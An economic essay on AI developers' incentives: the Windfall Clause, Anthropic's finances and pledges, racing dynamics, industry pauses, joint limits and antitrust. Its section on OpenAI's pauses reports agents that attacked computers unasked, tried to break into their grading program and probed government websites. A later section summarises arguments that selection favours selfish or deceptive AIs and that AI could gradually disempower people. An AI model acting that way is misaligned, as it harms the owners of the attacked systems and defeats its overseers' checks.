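In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of commitment in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signed the clause would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The clause is meant to spread the gains from advanced AI, which might otherwise go to the owners of one or two companies.

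Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year. Under a clause, a company might owe nothing on its first $120 billion of yearly profit, 1 percent of profit between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, 20 percent of profit between $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion, and 50 percent of anything above that.

| Yearly profit | Given away | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
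| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to sign while such profits are unlikely. The promise costs little at that stage, and it may please employees and governments. They also argue that American courts would probably accept it, as they do other corporate gifts. A director would find it much harder to justify giving away $371 billion if the company had made no promise before the money arrived.

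The clause wouldn't make a company seek less profit. The company would still keep at least half of every extra dollar, so the plan that earned the most before the payment would also earn the most after it.

The clause would make the company slightly more cautious about gambles, because the rate rises with profit. For example, the company might have to choose between a certain profit of $6 trillion and an even chance of $12.2 trillion or nothing. The gamble is worth $6.1 trillion on average, so a company that values money linearly would take it if there were no clause. Under the clause, the company would keep $5.03 trillion of the certain profit but an average of only $4.96 trillion from the gamble, so it would choose the certain profit. It would still take the gamble if the possible gain were large enough or the odds good enough.

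A company could also avoid paying by spending everything it earned on research and expansion, so that it never showed a profit. It might then become the most powerful company in the world and owe nothing. A company with profits of several trillion dollars might also be stronger than the governments whose courts would have to enforce the clause. The clause therefore works best for a company that distributes profits to its owners and respects the law.

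Anthropic has made gifts that don't depend on a future windfall. It placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price. They have no general vote, so the fund can benefit from the company's profits but can't restrain the company.

Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. A founder with $20 billion in equity would still keep $4 billion. Giving away equity doesn't reduce the founders' control, because their 50.1 percent of the vote comes from the separate Class F share. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 percent and keep their say over the company.

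The pledge limits how much the founders will keep, which may weaken any temptation to take risks for personal gain. But it doesn't give them a reason to think Anthropic has earned enough, because the causes they support could always use more money.

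## Capital, rivalry and restraint among AI developers

The charters of OpenAI and Anthropic let directors give up profit for safety. That freedom is of little use if a developer that slows down runs out of money or loses its customers to a faster rival. Those risks depend on how much the companies have promised to spend and how quickly rivals could overtake them.

### Bills for computing power

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing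 capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead.

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895 billion comes to $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If half of it fell due in the first five years, the company would owe $90 billion a year, a third more than that revenue, and would have to grow or find someone else to use the computers.

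Anthropic has large cash reserves for now. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A private placement raised another $26 billion. Together, these sums would cover even $90 billion a year in computing bills for more than two years.

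OpenAI is still private and publishes no quarterly accounts. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected its annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. By August 2026 OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue and its losses were widening, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

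OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share offering in June and then delayed the offering. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By December the company was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors but had raised only about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). A company that needs new investors to cover its losses has to keep giving them reasons to expect growth, so OpenAI is probably closer than Anthropic to facing a growth imperative.

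### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by November 28, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. To see what growth these values require, suppose investors want a 10 percent yearly return and receive no dividends for ten years. After that, the company earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue and is worth 20 times its yearly profit. (The valuation formula gives that multiple for a company that pays out all its profit and grows by 5 percent a year.)

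| Market value now | Value needed in ten years | Yearly profit needed | Yearly revenue needed | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.76 trillion | $4.56 trillion | $228 billion | $913 billion | 30% |
| $1 trillion | $2.59 trillion | $130 billion | $519 billion | 23% |

The company has just grown twelvefold in a year, but it would have to sustain 30 percent annual growth for a decade to reach $913 billion in revenue, more than any company took in during 2025. If competition held profit to 10 percent of revenue, revenue would have to grow by 42 percent a year to justify the first-day price.

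Anthropic can survive a fall in its share price, as it did in its first week of trading, because the price reflects investors' hopes. Its computing contracts are effectively debts, which it must pay even if the share price falls.

### Would a slower developer lose?

Amodei and Altman have both criticized the race among AI developers. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks the whole industry to slow down. NPR reports that in November Altman called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and a bad thing.

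Anthropic's prospectus contains a commercial version of the racing argument. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In the prospectus, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic says that its models already write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. But companies use the risk factors section of a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, because investors can sue over a risk that was left out, so the section is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic is to lose to its rivals.

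Whether a delay is fatal depends on whether gains in capability speed up further gains. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, the leader is always 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, so that doublings take six months, then three, then one and a half, that ratio grows.

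| Months from the start | Leader | Developer three months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

In the second case, a developer that paused briefly could lose everything, at least until chip shortages or the time needed for experiments slowed the leader down. Slowing down also matters most for safety in this case. Amodei thinks AI has been speeding up AI research across the industry since roughly the summer of 2026, and gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

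The market so far looks more like the first case. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Developers with far less money have stayed close, evidently because knowledge spreads through published research, imitation and departing staff. One developer could still break away later, and a single measurement can't show whether the gap is widening.

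Falling prices make it much riskier for a developer to stop development altogether than to slow down. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $53 in three months and less than $8 in a year. If a developer froze its models for a year, customers could get the same performance elsewhere for a small fraction of the price. A developer that held back only its most dangerous capabilities could still make its existing models cheaper.

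Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a leading, well-funded developer can lose ground for some months without being ruined. Mowshowitz says that users disliked several of Anthropic's models while an OpenAI model impressed them, and that the company struggled relative to its rivals. Its revenue still rose by 47 percent. Few rivals could take all its customers at once, since every developer is short of computing power. But a weak quarter during a boom isn't the same as deliberately falling behind for a year.

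### What restraint has cost

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after a swarm of its agents attacked computers without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the pause covered only part of its training.

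The second pause came after agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It lasted from September 20 to October 1, and OpenAI then resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the new safeguards.

If such a pause postponed all of OpenAI's future profits by 11 days, and investors require a 10 percent annual return, a company worth $1.25 trillion would lose roughly 0.3 percent of its value, or $3.6 billion. The cost would be higher if customers left for good, and lower if the pause delayed only some models. A profit maximizer would pay $3.6 billion to reduce the chance of a company-destroying disaster by half a percentage point.

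OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to stop. Attacks on other people's computers invite lawsuits, and California sued the company over the first incident in November, as NPR reported. Another incident could also have brought stricter regulation or frightened away business customers. OpenAI may also have acted out of conviction. During the second pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI paused both times after public failures and resumed within weeks, much as an airline grounds a plane until engineers have fixed it.

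Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability before facing any comparable scandal. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

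Liability is a less likely motive, because a foreign victim would find it hard to win damages from a Chinese company for what a stranger did with a free model. Concern about regulation and reputation is more likely, because Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and couldn't recall them after a disaster. A government might then ban Moonshot's models, and foreign businesses might avoid them. The sacrifice was also small, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in December.

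Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by fear of the authorities. The company refused to give the government permission to use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Because the government was punishing restraint, the most likely motives are conviction and a desire for the good opinion of staff and customers. But the dispute could also hurt the company's reputation, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers could delay purchases or stay away.

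Amodei argues that restraint can benefit a company by improving its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to keep its influence, which pushes others to race as well.

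### Limits for everyone

A developer that won't slow down alone may be glad to slow down if its rivals do too. Suppose three developers each take in $100 billion a year and spend $60 billion of it on new models, for a profit of $40 billion. If one of them halves its spending and loses a third of its customers, its profit drops to about $37 billion. If all three halve their spending and keep their customers, each makes $70 billion. Support for joint limits therefore doesn't show that a company is satisfied with its current profit, because a company that wanted as much profit as possible would support them too.

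Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one that would let rivals check each other's promises. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too.

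Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Anthropic's motives, pointing out that the company was leading the AI race and about to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown does favor the leader. But Altman agreed while OpenAI was behind on revenue, so protecting a lead can't be the whole explanation. Both companies could have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

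In November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

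Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. A limit would forbid developers from going below a set perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting text.

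Antitrust law is also an obstacle to any such agreement, because it forbids competitors to agree to offer customers less. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need to prove that the companies agreed, since similar public statements aren't enough. If they prove it, safety may be a poor defence for the agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would be dangerous.

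Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other, and American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for one. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would bind even developers that do not want to be careful, and that would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

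### When AI takes over the decisions

Ordinary firms pursue profit less intensely than they could, in large part because their human managers avoid quarrels, overlook better methods and work limited hours. Two arguments about AI imply that these limits may not last.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will work on AI systems as natural selection works on animals. Systems differ, developers copy the successful ones, and some spread faster than others. A company that lets AI make its decisions will act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for people, so its rivals will have to do the same. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be those best at gaining influence, including by selfish or deceptive means.

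*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. When AI can do the work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence, even if the AI isn't selfish. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. A company run mostly by AI would have fewer people whose departure could seriously harm it.

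AI could remove some kinds of slack. The Indian textile owners didn't know about better practices, and AI can give cheap advice to any firm that asks. A supermarket chain could let AI set a separate price for every store. A manager who dislikes the quarrels over closing a plant will face fewer quarrels if machines run it. Even contented owners might expand. The contractor who turned down a larger business because it meant 20 more employees might accept one that AI could run.

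Evidence on market selection gives reason to doubt that competition will force all this quickly. Less productive firms often survive for decades, and managers who face little competition can use AI to make their own jobs easier instead of raising profits. But that evidence comes from industries where the differences between firms were modest. In the earlier example of growth out of retained earnings, a firm with twice its rival's return needed 47 years to take 90 percent of the market. If AI raised the firm's return to 40 percent while its rival earned 10 percent, the firm would need about nine years.

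Handing over decisions to AI also has costs for the firm. Suppose a human check costs $20 and catches an AI mistake that would cost the firm $500. The check pays for itself if the AI makes that mistake more than 4 percent of the time. If each mistake also does $1,500 of damage to outsiders, the check benefits society as a whole at any error rate above 1 percent. Between 1 and 4 percent, a profit-maximizing firm drops this socially beneficial check unless the law makes it pay for the whole $2,000. Liability can therefore keep people involved for longer, though not once mistakes become very rare, and it offers little protection against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

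Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will often be too unreliable to make business sense, and that recklessness can hurt a company in the market. Uber and Cruise both stopped developing self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. This example works best where accidents are visible and customers or regulators can respond in time. It applies less well to gradual changes, such as a company slowly ceasing to consult its staff, because there is no single accident to investigate.

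AI managers would still need someone to set their goals. An owner like Craig Newmark could instruct one to keep the listings free and the company small, and it might follow that instruction more faithfully than a human successor would. Kulveit and his co-authors find this only partly reassuring, because such owners would have to withstand competition from firms that don't restrain themselves, and most people own too little of any company to instruct its managers.
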